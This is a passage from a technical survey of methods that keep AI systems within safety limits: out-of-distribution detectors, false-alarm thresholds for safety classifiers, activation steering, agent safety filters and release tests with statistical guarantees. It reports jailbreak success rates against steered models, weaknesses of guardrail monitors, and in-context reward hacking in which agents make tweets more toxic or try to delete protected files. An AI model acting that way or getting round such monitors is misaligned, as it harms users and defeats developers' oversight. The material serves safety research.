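WOODS had the lowest average miss rate as long as the wild data contained familiar pictures. When all the wild data were unfamiliar, Outlier Exposure did slightly better on average and much better on photographs of house numbers, where it missed 46.5% and WOODS missed 62.1%. Even when only half the wild data were unfamiliar, Outlier Exposure had a small lead on house numbers and textures. This suggests that WOODS helps mainly by coping with mixed data, as it was designed to. But every method missed about half or more of the unfamiliar pictures, which is poor for a safety device.

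Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tuned the methods on pictures they knew to be unfamiliar, although WOODS is meant for developers who have no such pictures. They describe a way to tune on the unlabeled mixture instead, but the main results don't use it.

Wild data can also contain familiar objects in bad conditions, such as a car in snow. WOODS tends to flag these pictures as unfamiliar, because its objective is to flag as much of the wild data as possible. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with SCONE, which counts a familiar training picture as a violation unless its energy is below a negative margin, not merely below zero. The margin leads the detector to treat similar but degraded pictures as familiar too.

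In a test with noisy versions of familiar photographs, WOODS classified 52.76% of the pictures correctly, compared with 75.05% for an ordinary classifier. SCONE classified 84.69% correctly, but its miss rate on unfamiliar pictures was 10.86%, up from 2.11% with WOODS. Developers who use SCONE therefore have to decide how many misses they will accept to get better recognition.

### A re-evaluation on plant images

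In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested WOODS and several alternatives on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, with cars, textures and flowers as the unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the miss rates when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of the leaves.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Outlier Exposure | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
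| Energy with a fixed penalty | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| WOODS | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% |

The fixed penalty clearly performed better than WOODS, but it trained on a clean set of outliers, while WOODS received an unlabeled mixture of outliers and leaves in roughly equal parts. The result shows how valuable clean outliers are when developers can get them, but not whether a fixed penalty would perform better with the same data.

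Shah's training problems are more worrying for constrained methods. At first, the penalty coefficient on the false-alarm constraint grew past 20, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Training became stable only after Shah cut the multiplier's step size from 0.1 to 0.001, capped the penalty coefficient at 5, and loosened the false-alarm limit from 0.05 to 0.1.

Unlike the smaller steps and the cap, which change how the algorithm looks for a solution, loosening the limit changes the problem, so a developer with a firm 5% requirement couldn't do it. Shah had limited computing power and tried only a few settings per method, so better tuning might have made the looser limit unnecessary.

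### Limits during training or a cut-off afterwards

Developers can limit false alarms during training, as WOODS does, or train a score by any method and choose the cut-off afterwards. The second approach meets the limit much more reliably.

A classifier that meets a false-alarm limit on its training data tends to exceed that limit on new data. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, shows that the false-alarm rate exceeds the limit even on average, and attributes this to over-optimism. Training searches many classifiers for one that has few misses and appears to meet the limit, but some appear to meet it only because of luck in the training sample.

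One remedy is to train under a tighter limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* proves how much tightening is enough for weighted votes among M simple classifiers. With n harmless training examples, the limit on the smooth proxy for the false-alarm rate becomes

$$\alpha-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n},\qquad \kappa=4\sqrt2\,K\sqrt{\log\frac{2M}{\delta}},$$

where δ is the accepted risk of breaking the true limit, and K is the steepest slope of the proxy, which is 1 for the hinge. For 100 simple classifiers, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, κ is about 16.3. The tightened limit is then below zero, and so impossible to meet, unless there are more than about 2.6 million harmless examples. Choosing a cut-off afterwards takes 299. The theorem needs so much more data because it covers every possible weighted vote at once, whereas the cut-off method deals with a single score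 that no longer changes.

However, moving the cut-off can't improve the score itself. Suppose detector A catches 95% of harmful requests at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 40% at 1%, while detector B catches 90% at 5% and 70% at 1%. B is far better if the limit is 1%, yet training for good overall performance could easily produce A. Training under the limit can steer towards B.

The two approaches can be combined, though none of these studies compares them directly. A sensible procedure is to use the limit in training to get a score that works well at low false-alarm rates, then set the final cut-off on held-out harmless examples. The WOODS evaluation came close to this procedure, but it set the cut-off on test data, which gives no guarantee for new pictures.

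### Scores that leave no room for a cut-off

Some detectors can't meet a strict limit without losing most of their usefulness, because they give too many items the same score. When Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, answers only "safe" or "unsafe", developers who need a 1% false-alarm rate have no cut-off to adjust. Used this way in one test in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), it wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases and missed 15% of violations. On a set of attacks against AI agents, it wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases and missed 46% of violations.

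Detectors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can have the same problem. Na (2026) examined one with 3 billion weights that screens text and images in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* The detector's scores come from the probabilities it assigns to its final verdict, and 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1. At a false-alarm limit of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

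Such a large loss can arise when, for example, a detector gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. To get a false-alarm rate between zero and 10%, the detector has to flag a random selection of the answers that score 1. Flagging one-tenth of them reduces false alarms to 1%, but it also reduces detection from 80% to 8%.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in detecting unsafe content and false statements, where reasoning improves accuracy but sometimes reduces detection at strict cut-offs. Comparing detectors by overall accuracy can therefore favor the wrong one for a system with a tight limit on false alarms.

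Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion weights and gives a score without writing out reasoning. It recognized harmful answers slightly better than the reasoning detector, with an F1 score (which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alerts that are correct) of 77.3 against 76.6. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of about ten seconds. Its scores are spread more evenly between 0 and 1, so developers can adjust the cut-off. But Na tested only one family of reasoning detectors and doesn't report how many harmful answers ResponseGuard catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, so its advantage under a strict limit is plausible but unproven.

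A detector with graded scores can also pass its least certain cases to a person or a slower system. When ResponseGuard did this with half of all cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. But that figure combines false alarms and missed harm, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* warns that a low combined rate doesn't ensure that both are low. For example, a detector that decides 100 cases, 95 of them harmless, and lets them all through has a combined error rate of 5% but misses all five harmful cases.

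ResponseGuard is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence and stop it partway. With a cut-off of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose this cut-off to stop harm early rather than to meet a strict limit. Repeated checks make such a limit harder to meet, because every sentence is another chance for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless answer of 30 sentences would have a 26% chance of interruption. To limit false alarms per answer, developers can record the highest score each held-out harmless answer reaches and choose the cut-off from those scores.

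## Enforcing constraints while the system runs

A detector can block a bad answer but can't supply a better one. Without retraining the model, developers can also change which of its possible answers it returns, adjust its internal calculations, or replace an action before it takes effect. These methods suit companies whose limits change often, and some also work for companies that rent a model and can't alter its weights. They require extra computation on every request, and the system still needs a rule for cases where every option breaks the limit.

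### Reweighting the possible answers

Dai and colleagues' training problem has an exact solution if the model can produce any distribution of answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, a method that uses this solution without changing the model's weights.

As before, r is an answer's reward, c its cost, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, β the penalty weight on drift, and τ the limit on average cost. For one request and a fixed multiplier λ, the task is to choose a probability q(y) for each answer so as to maximize

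$$\sum_y q(y)\bigl[r(y)-\lambda c(y)\bigr]-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which requires a second multiplier, η. At the maximum, the derivative for each answer is zero:

$$r(y)-\lambda c(y)-\beta\Bigl(\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Bigr)+\eta=0.$$

Solving for q(y) gives the best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Bigl(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Bigr),$$

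where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal solution for SafeDPO rules out harmful answers altogether, whereas this one only makes costly answers less likely.

The only unknown left is λ. Putting the solution back into the Lagrangian gives a function of that one number:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\log Z_\lambda(x)\bigr]+\lambda\tau,\qquad g'(\lambda)=\tau-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c].$$

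The correct multiplier λ minimizes g. If the average cost is within the limit at λ = 0, the multiplier is 0. Otherwise, it is the value at which the average cost equals the limit. The second derivative of g is the average variance of the cost divided by β, which can't be negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost. This lets a program find λ by repeatedly halving an interval. There is no duality gap if some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit.

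Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability. One has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. With β = 1, the costly answer gets a weight of $e^{2-\lambda}$ and the harmless one a weight of $e$, so the costly answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{\lambda-1})$. This probability is also the average cost, which has a limit of 0.3.

| Multiplier tried | Probability of the costly answer | Next step |
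|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | raise |
| 2 | 0.27 | lower |
| 1 | 0.50 | raise |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | raise |
| 1.75 | 0.32 | raise |
| 1.875 | 0.29 | lower |
| about 1.85 | 0.30 | stop |

The constraint lowers the average reward from 1.73 to 1.30. Unlike primal-dual training, this search for the multiplier leaves the model's weights alone.

Before LARA, *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) used the same closed form in training, by finding the multiplier and then fine-tuning the model once with that multiplier fixed.

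### LARA in practice

To estimate λ for real models, LARA's developers collected 2,000 requests, had the starting model write 20 answers to each, and scored all 40,000 answers. They then applied λ mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest value of r − λc. With N at 20, each request requires generating and scoring 20 answers instead of generating one.

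*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* treats best-of-N as covered by the exact theory, but choosing the highest-scoring answer differs from sampling in proportion to the weights. In the example above, the costly answer scores 0.15 and the harmless one scores 1. Best-of-20 returns the costly answer only if all 20 samples are costly, which happens about once in a million requests. The average cost is almost zero instead of 0.3, and the assistant loses more reward than the limit requires. Choosing one of the 20 samples at random, in proportion to $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, would come much closer to 0.3.

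Real answers have a wide range of scores, so the effect is less abrupt. In tests on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, the measured average was usually a little below the limit:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

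The multiplier measures how much the objective worsens as the limit is tightened. It grows tenfold as the limit moves from −4.25 to −4.50, and at −5 no multiplier is large enough to enforce the limit. Developers learn this during calibration, before anyone uses the system. But if all 20 answers to a single request are harmful, best-of-20 still returns one of them.

The limits are hard to interpret. The main tests used −4 for Llama and +0.8 for a Qwen model whose answers had higher costs to begin with. Neither limit corresponds to a known rate of harmful answers, because LARA's cost models learned from rankings of answers, without the safety labels that give zero a meaning in Dai and colleagues' cost model.

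LARA also comes with a theorem that the estimated multiplier approaches the correct one as the numbers of requests and answers grow. The theorem's error bound is far too loose to justify the sample sizes used in the experiments. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 2, the error term for 20 answers per request is about 18,000, although an average cost can't be wrong by more than 2. Reducing that term below 0.1 would take about 670 billion answers per request. The measured costs in the table are much better evidence that the calibration works.

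On 1,024 test requests, the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored LARA with best-of-N as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same Llama answers, its ratings were almost the same with the multiplier at 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2.

The LARA paper attributes this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other graders, which suggests that it mostly rated overall quality. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the multiplier mainly changed features that affect only the reward and cost models' scores. Human ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

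Instead of writing 20 answers, the model can write one, with r − λc applied along the way to favor fragments of text that lead to better scores. This takes less compute, but the exact theory no longer holds because the correct probability of the next fragment depends on every possible continuation. According to the reward model, all the methods of this kind made Llama less helpful than its starting version. The strongest used a model trained to predict the final score of an unfinished answer, while the weaker ones mostly relied on scores that don't suit unfinished text.

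### Steering internal states

A language model can also be corrected before it produces its next piece of text. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. Chen and colleagues' method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns a region of safe states and moves unsafe states into it.

A polytope is a region with flat faces, like a cut gem, but usually in many more than three dimensions. Each face corresponds to one linear constraint, so a state is inside if it meets all K of them:

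$$\phi_k^\top f\le\xi_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here f is a list of features computed from the internal state, and the program learns the directions $\phi_k$ and the limits $\xi_k$ from texts labeled safe or unsafe. A safe text should meet every constraint, but an unsafe one only has to violate one of them. The main part of the training loss is therefore

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\kappa+\phi_k^\top f-\xi_k\bigr]_+\;+\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl[\kappa-\phi_z^\top f+\xi_z\bigr]_+,$$

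where κ is a safety margin and z is the face that the program assigns to each unsafe text. Computing the polytope exactly from the examples would be impractical, because the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The program detects harm by checking the K inequalities. It steers by searching for the smallest change to the internal state that satisfies them all, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, and it leaves states that already satisfy them unchanged. Suppose there are two features, with limits $f_1\le 1$ and $f_1+f_2\le 1.5$. The state (0.6, 1.2) meets the first limit but exceeds the second by 0.3. If the program could change the features directly, moving to (0.6, 0.9) would be one of the smallest corrections.

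Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine attack methods. For each model, they trained SaP on attacks from the three most effective methods, excluding one advanced method reserved for testing.

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | Successful attacks with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But under many attacks, SaP made the models, especially Ministral, produce incoherent text. Incoherent text counts as a failed attack, so some of the improvement may come from broken answers instead of sensible refusals. This problem wouldn't lower MMLU accuracy, because MMLU questions aren't attacks and seldom need steering.

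Chen and colleagues also steered with an ordinary neural classifier that had as many weights as SaP. On Llama 2, that classifier labeled 97.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, but steering with it gave a weaker defense. They attribute the polytope's stronger defense to its simple geometry. Simple geometry may help because a small change can get a state past a complicated classifier without changing what the model writes.

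Another comparison used the polytope only as a detector, refusing every request it flagged. On Ministral, this cut MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the detector blocked many exam questions. Steering with a polytope left the score intact, so false alarms seem to do less damage when they cause a small correction instead of a refusal.

Much of SaP's success depends on the concept encoder, a small extra layer that turns the internal state into features, few of which are active at once. In a HarmBench test on Ministral, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time without the encoder and 1.7% with it. The encoder also made the faces easier to interpret. In texts about child abuse, one face reacted mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, although training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Adding faces helped up to about 20 or 30, but many faces stayed inactive.

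SaP has no formal guarantee. Existing theory on learning polytopes rests on assumptions that developers can't easily check for a language model. The program takes only a few steps towards each correction, so a steered state may still lie outside the safe region. Steering requires access to the model's internals and solving an additional small optimization problem for every fragment that violates a constraint. If no nearby state is safe, the program has no fallback such as a refusal, so it moves the state as far as it can and the model continues from there. This may explain some of the incoherent answers.

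### Replacing an action before it is too late

An agent's action can be harmless in itself and still make later harm unavoidable. A safety filter predicts such outcomes and substitutes a safer action. Engineers have long used these filters for robots and vehicles. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents.

The filter starts from a margin ℓ, which is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation z is the smallest margin that the system will reach if it does everything possible to stay safe:

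$$V(z)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time t and π is a rule for choosing actions. If the value is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure. The filter estimates Q(z, a), the value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the agent's action if Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

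One of Pandya and colleagues' shopping tests illustrates the difference. An agent had to bring a cart of seven items, worth $469.89, under a budget of $50, and could remove only five items before checkout. An unfiltered agent based on Llama 3.1 first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, after which it could still have succeeded. It then removed one costing $14.47, which left it with two removals and four items, priced at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. Removing the two most expensive would still have left $50.99 in the cart, so the agent could no longer meet the budget.

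A check on the current total would have approved that third removal because it made the cart cheaper. An accurate value function, counting only the total at checkout, would have valued the removal at −$0.99, so the filter would have removed something else. The unfiltered agent ended with a $118.98 bill, while ReGuard brought the same cart down to $40.94.

Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail ReGuard by reinforcement learning in simulators, starting from a 1-billion-parameter language model. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one GPU, depending on the task. ReGuard can protect different agents without access to their weights.

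In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed between obstacles, and each model received a written description of the scene. These are the results when the guardrails did all the steering:

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
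| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter with full access, which failed in 13.2% of runs, perhaps because failure was unavoidable from some starting positions. ReGuard was worse at giving warnings than at driving. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which it would fail to recover, because it overestimated its ability to do so.

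Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three Llama agents and compared it with plain refusal. For the refusals, they trained a detector, modeled on Llama Guard, that stopped the run whenever it predicted that the next action would cause a collision. This detector had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation prevented the crash, and it did not help the agents reach the goal more often. ReGuard had the highest rate of safe arrivals with all three agents.

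Adding a recovery policy to the refusal detector hardly improved its results, even when that policy drove almost as well as the filter with full access. The detector looked only one step ahead, so recovery was often impossible by the time it raised an alarm. This is good evidence for training the monitor and the recovery policy together. It is weaker evidence for tasks where the system can safely stop acting, unlike a car moving at 10 meters per second. A shopping agent, for example, can avoid overspending by declining to check out.

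The other results are weaker. ReGuard kept seven of eight shopping carts within budget, compared with five for its untrained version, but GPT-4o matched that without special training. In a third test, ReGuard's advice to a simulated driver reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard was given the correct direction in both cases, so the test measured how persuasively it could phrase advice.

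If the value function were exact and the environment predictable, a system that started with a positive value could always avoid failure. But ReGuard's value function is learned, and Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for it. If every action has a negative value, the filter still chooses the highest-valued one, which may delay or soften the failure but may not prevent it. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and the guardrail must be retrained for each new safety rule.

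### Choosing among candidates under a chance constraint

A safety filter needs a model that predicts what happens next. Kim and colleagues' framework, which limits the probability of a violation, can also work on single answers. A system proposes several candidates, a classifier evaluates each one, and a program picks the best candidate whose estimated probability of being unsafe is within the limit.

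The classifier's label is not itself a probability, so the program calculates one from labeled test data with Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of candidate answers are harmful, and the classifier labels 2% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones as harmless. The probability that an answer labeled harmless is actually harmful is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.10}{0.02\times0.10+0.95\times0.90}\approx0.23\%,$$

which meets a 1% limit. If 40% of candidates were harmful, the result would be about 1.4%, and the same label would no longer be enough. The user of the framework has to supply this starting percentage.

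The framework uses the same test data for training and evaluation, so the classifier's measured error rates may be too optimistic. Kim and colleagues compensate with a conservative test. It asks how the counts would change if each example's scores moved by a certain amount, and uses the least favorable result. Suppose this gives a range of 1% to 5% for harmful answers labeled harmless, and a minimum of 90% for harmless ones. The estimate then rises from 0.23% to

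$$\frac{0.05\times0.10}{0.01\times0.10+0.90\times0.90}\approx0.62\%.$$

Any action that passes the conservative test is guaranteed to meet the real limit, but only if the test data cover the cases that occur in use, similar inputs receive similar scores, the starting percentage is right, and a safe default action exists. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike anything in the data could undermine the guarantee.

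The calculation above applies to an answer known only by its label, but the program also prefers answers with high rewards. If 16 candidates are all labeled "harmless" and each has an independent 0.23% risk of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 3.7%. If a harmful answer to a harmful request looks especially helpful, the program will tend to pick it whenever the classifier misses it. A developer can check for this effect by measuring harm among the answers the system finally selects.

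Kim and colleagues also prove a scaling law. To keep both kinds of classification error below α, the expected number of test examples needed is at most

$$A\,\alpha^{-2n},$$

where A is a constant and n is the number of dimensions in the input. Halving the error multiplies this bound by $4^n$, which is about a million for an input with ten dimensions. For text, with far more dimensions, the law gives little practical guidance on how much data to collect.

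In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulator supplied 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe examples. With a very strict limit, the robot collided 3 times in 10 million actions, while ordinary Lagrangian training led to 1,000 to 3,000 collisions at the same level of performance. When every candidate action looked unsafe, the robot slowed down or stopped, which was a safe default in this task.

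For text, a model with 1.3 billion weights generated 16 candidate answers, and a smaller model classified them. If it classified all 16 as harmful, the system returned a fixed refusal. The system balanced safety and helpfulness better than the language model alone, and violations stayed below the chosen limits. But one simpler version, which discarded answers flagged by an ordinarily trained classifier, did about as well. The labels came from the cost model of Dai and colleagues, not from human judges. Kim and colleagues put the extra computation for text at 18%.

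### Letting a language model write the constraints

Every method so far needs someone to define or label harm in advance, but an agent with an open-ended job may face risks that nobody listed. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the constraints for each task.

They address in-context reward hacking, in which an agent starts to cause harm as it uses feedback to improve its results, even if nobody attacks it. For example, an agent that rewrites tweets to attract more engagement may make them more toxic, and one told to clear out files may try to delete protected ones.

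Before the task starts, LCO prompts the model to act as a safety expert and write three to five specific constraints, such as a ban on deleting protected files. LCO then adds these constraints to the instructions. The agent proposes several candidate actions, and an evaluator scores them. The language model combines the best candidates into new ones and rewrites the worst. Finally, GPT-4o ranks all the candidates and picks the one with the best balance of safety and usefulness. If every candidate violates the constraints, the agent stops.

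Wan and colleagues call this constrained optimization, but their formula for each step subtracts side effects from the reward as a fixed penalty. The constraints act as limits only at the end, when the system rejects the pool if every candidate breaks them.

They tested LCO in ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which agents use software tools. GPT-4 judged how often the agents behaved unsafely:

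| Agent | Without LCO | With LCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.69% | 6.99% |
| GPT-4 | 22.22% | 6.99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.53% | 4.17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.10% | 6.29% |

The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because a second set of results in the same study gives LCO's rate as 2.08% for GPT-3.5 and 0.69% for GPT-4. The study doesn't explain why the two sets differ. OpenAI models also served as both selector and judge, so they may have overlooked the same problems at both stages.

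With LCO, toxicity grew in 37% of GPT-4 runs on the tweet task, down from 76%, and in 46% of GPT-3.5 runs, down from 55%. Simply telling the model to put safety first led to lower rates than LCO for GPT-3.5 (42% versus 46%) and Qwen (35% versus 43%).

The quality of the constraints matters. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, toxicity grew in 56% of runs without constraints, 52% when Qwen2.5 wrote them, 46% when GPT-3.5 wrote its own, and 36% when Llama 3.1 405B wrote them. Wan and colleagues interpret this as robustness, because every set of constraints helped. But Qwen2.5's constraints lowered the rate by only four percentage points, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand which model writes good ones.

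Considering more candidates makes the agent safer up to a point, at a rapidly rising cost:

| Number of candidates | Unsafe behavior | Model calls per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 18.84% | 4.6 | 2.6 s |
| 1 | 8.57% | 8.2 | 4.5 s |
| 3 | 4.35% | 24.4 | 9.3 s |
| 5 | 4.29% | 34.5 | 12.5 s |

Moving from an ordinary agent to LCO with a single candidate brings most of the safety improvement and less than doubles the number of calls. Going from three candidates to five adds about ten calls per task but barely improves safety.

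LCO does not guarantee that an agent will avoid harm, because the model may leave out the constraint that matters or misjudge whether an action violates it. Developers could reduce the first risk by adding their own fixed rules to the list. Stopping when no candidate is acceptable does no damage if the task is posting a tweet, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before it started. LCO has no recovery policy to restore them.

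## Whether a constraint met in development holds in use

A model can meet a limit in every test its developers run and still exceed it in use. The test examples may have been unusually easy by chance, users may send requests unlike those in the test, or the test may have measured something other than harm. Collecting more examples of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

### From the examples to the population

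Training enforces a constraint on a finite set of examples, but the requirement covers every request that could come from the same source. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) worked out how many examples are needed for a constraint that holds on them to nearly hold on the whole population.

Let f* be the lowest value of the objective that any available model can reach while meeting every limit on the population. Let $\hat\theta$ be the best model that meets every limit on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

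$$f(\hat\theta)\le f^*+t\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_i(\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon_i+t\quad\text{for every constraint},$$

provided that the objective and each constraint have at least

$$N=C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{t^2}$$

examples. Here t is the tolerance, C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the available models can fit. A constraint on every single output gets a weaker guarantee, since it may fail on a share t of cases.

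Apart from the constant, learning with constraints takes the same number of examples as learning without them, so constraints don't make learning statistically harder, although they can make the optimization much harder. Greater confidence requires few extra examples because δ appears only inside a logarithm, but halving the tolerance requires four times as many.

A fixed penalty lacks the theorem's separate guarantees for f and g. Ordinary learning theory can guarantee only that their weighted sum, f + cg, will be about the same on new data as in training. With c = 1, for example, f could be 0.04 and g 0.01 in training, then 0.02 and 0.03 on new data. The sum would still be 0.05, but the harm rate, g, would have risen from 1% to 3%.

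For large networks, the formula is of little use for deciding how many examples to use. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would be reasonable for a 1% limit, but if C were 1 and d were a million, it would require about a trillion examples. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best feasible model on the examples, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a second result, for training with multipliers, which adds a fixed error that depends on how flexible the network is and how strict the limits are. In their account, this error affects only the objective, so more data still brings the model as close to meeting the limits as developers want. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) argue instead, in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, that guarantees of this kind can leave a violation that no amount of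 data removes, because the best multipliers determine only an average over several nearly tied models. In the earlier example with three assistants, the tied models had harm rates of 0% and 3%, and training could return the second, which breaks the 1% limit.

Rahimi and colleagues prove that the leftover violation disappears when no such tie exists and some further conditions hold. Their theorem covers kernel methods, an older family of models. The number of examples it requires depends on the unknown distribution of the data, and they also prove that no single number is enough for every distribution. Developers have to test a particular network to find out whether it meets its limits.

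### Separate data for the multipliers

The two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues trains the model's weights on one set of examples and sets the multipliers on another. A network with billions of weights can fit quirks of its training data that make a constraint appear to hold, while a few multipliers are much less able to overfit in this way.

In the simplest version, the program trains one model on the training set for each multiplier value in a fixed list. It then uses the second set only to evaluate those models. With 100 models and 10,000 examples in the second set, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that no model's true harm rate is more than about 2 percentage points above its measured rate. With a million examples, the margin is 0.2 points. These margins don't depend on the number of weights in the models.

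The model's performance on its objective still depends on model size and the training set. The guarantee covers a random mixture of models. The simplified versions that Cotter and colleagues used in their experiments have no guarantee, although they did keep violations on new data smaller. Each update also fits the multipliers a little more closely to the second set, so the final check needs examples that played no part in training.

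### Releasing a model only if it passes

The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes that final check part of the algorithm. An algorithm A that learns from data D must satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(g(A(D))\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm may also return no model. It splits the data in two, trains a candidate on one part, and uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the constrained quantity. It releases the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. For a mean cost $\bar C$ with standard deviation s, measured on n prompts, the 95% bound is approximately

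$$\bar C+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose a model's measured mean cost is −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model passes if the 95% upper confidence bound on the mean is below the limit of 0. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is −0.048 and the model passes. With 200 prompts, the bound is +0.016 and the model fails. The result also depends on which prompts are sampled. If the true mean is −0.1, the model would pass about 94% of tests with 1,000 prompts but only 41% of tests with 200.

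The guarantee caps how often the procedure releases a bad model. It doesn't mean that 95% of released models are good. If a team's training always produced models just over the limit, about 5% of them would pass, and every model the team released would break the limit. Repeated attempts raise the risk, so a team that tested 20 such models, each on fresh prompts, would have about a 64% chance of passing at least one.

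Before developing RAD, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, has the same basic problem as Safe RLHF but trains under a stricter limit, so that candidates are likely to pass the final test:

$$\bar C+K s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{z_B}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{z_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

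B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the number of prompts reserved for the test, and the z's depend on the confidence level. With 90% confidence, a batch of 64 answers, and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.69. The average cost in training would then have to be 0.69 standard deviations below the limit. Most of that margin is due to the small batch.

HC-RLHF's guarantee allowed it to return a model that exceeded the limit in up to 10% of trials, and it never did so in 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Zero failures in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just confirms the guarantee. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test stopping a bad model.

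Chittepu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under five limits, from 0 down to −12, with one run per setting. HC-RLHF met all five on a large set of held-out prompts. Safe RLHF met the limits down to −7 but exceeded them at −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness.

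The stricter training limit could explain the gain in harmlessness, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a similar margin. It doesn't explain the gain in helpfulness, since a stricter limit normally reduces helpfulness. The final test is the one contribution that changing a setting in Safe RLHF can't reproduce, though developers could add it to any training method.

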